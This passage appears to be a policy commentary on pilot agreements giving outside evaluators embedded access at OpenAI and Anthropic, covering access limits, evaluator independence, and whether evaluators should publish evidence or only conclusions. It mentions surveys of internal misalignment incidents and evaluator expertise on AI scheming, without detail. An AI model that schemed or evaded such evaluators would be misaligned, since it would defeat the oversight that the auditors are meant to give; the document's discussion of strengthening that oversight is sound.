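On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi thinks the four pilots are worthwhile but fall well short of that promise. The evaluators cannot see OpenAI's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot report publicly on internal-only models, which is particularly awkward because the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on the dangers of those models.

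Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi also quotes, called the METR agreement "extremely narrow". METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment that included internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is smaller.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the pilots as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. They may have a grievance, but they know better than most how OpenAI deals with evaluators.

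OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says the industry has no standard for such work yet, and that it developed the rules with the evaluators' input to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also connects the agreements with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is weaker than Altman's pledge, so OpenAI could satisfy the accord and still break his pledge. Apollo, which accepted the terms, called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. That description will look fair if the follow-on work goes ahead with wider access.

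Anthropic has also had critics. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

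It replies that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither source exists yet. METR doesn't have this problem, since it takes no payment for its risk assessments and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. It reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI, but thezvi thinks its pilot looks a lot like contract work.

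### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure the new access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Agreeing on what evaluators should publish is harder. Apollo Research argues that a third party can examine sensitive details of a training run and report only what it concludes, which makes the developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. Evaluators who work with several developers can also build expertise on scheming that no single company has much commercial reason to develop.

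In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post giving her personal views, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for anyone to certify that a company is safe. She argues that companies need the details to copy each other's methods, and outside scientists need them to help set standards. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators. If people saw only a verdict, a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone being able to tell.

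Cotra acknowledges that some redactions are unavoidable and that METR kept its own prompts and code out of its report on the Hugging Face incident. Her argument still seems stronger than Apollo's for a question like the one METR studied in November. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Readers can more easily accept a conclusion without the evidence when the evaluator is checking a simple fact, such as whether a company trained on a particular kind of data. But when experts who have seen all the evidence could reasonably disagree, readers who see only the conclusion can't tell how close the decision was.
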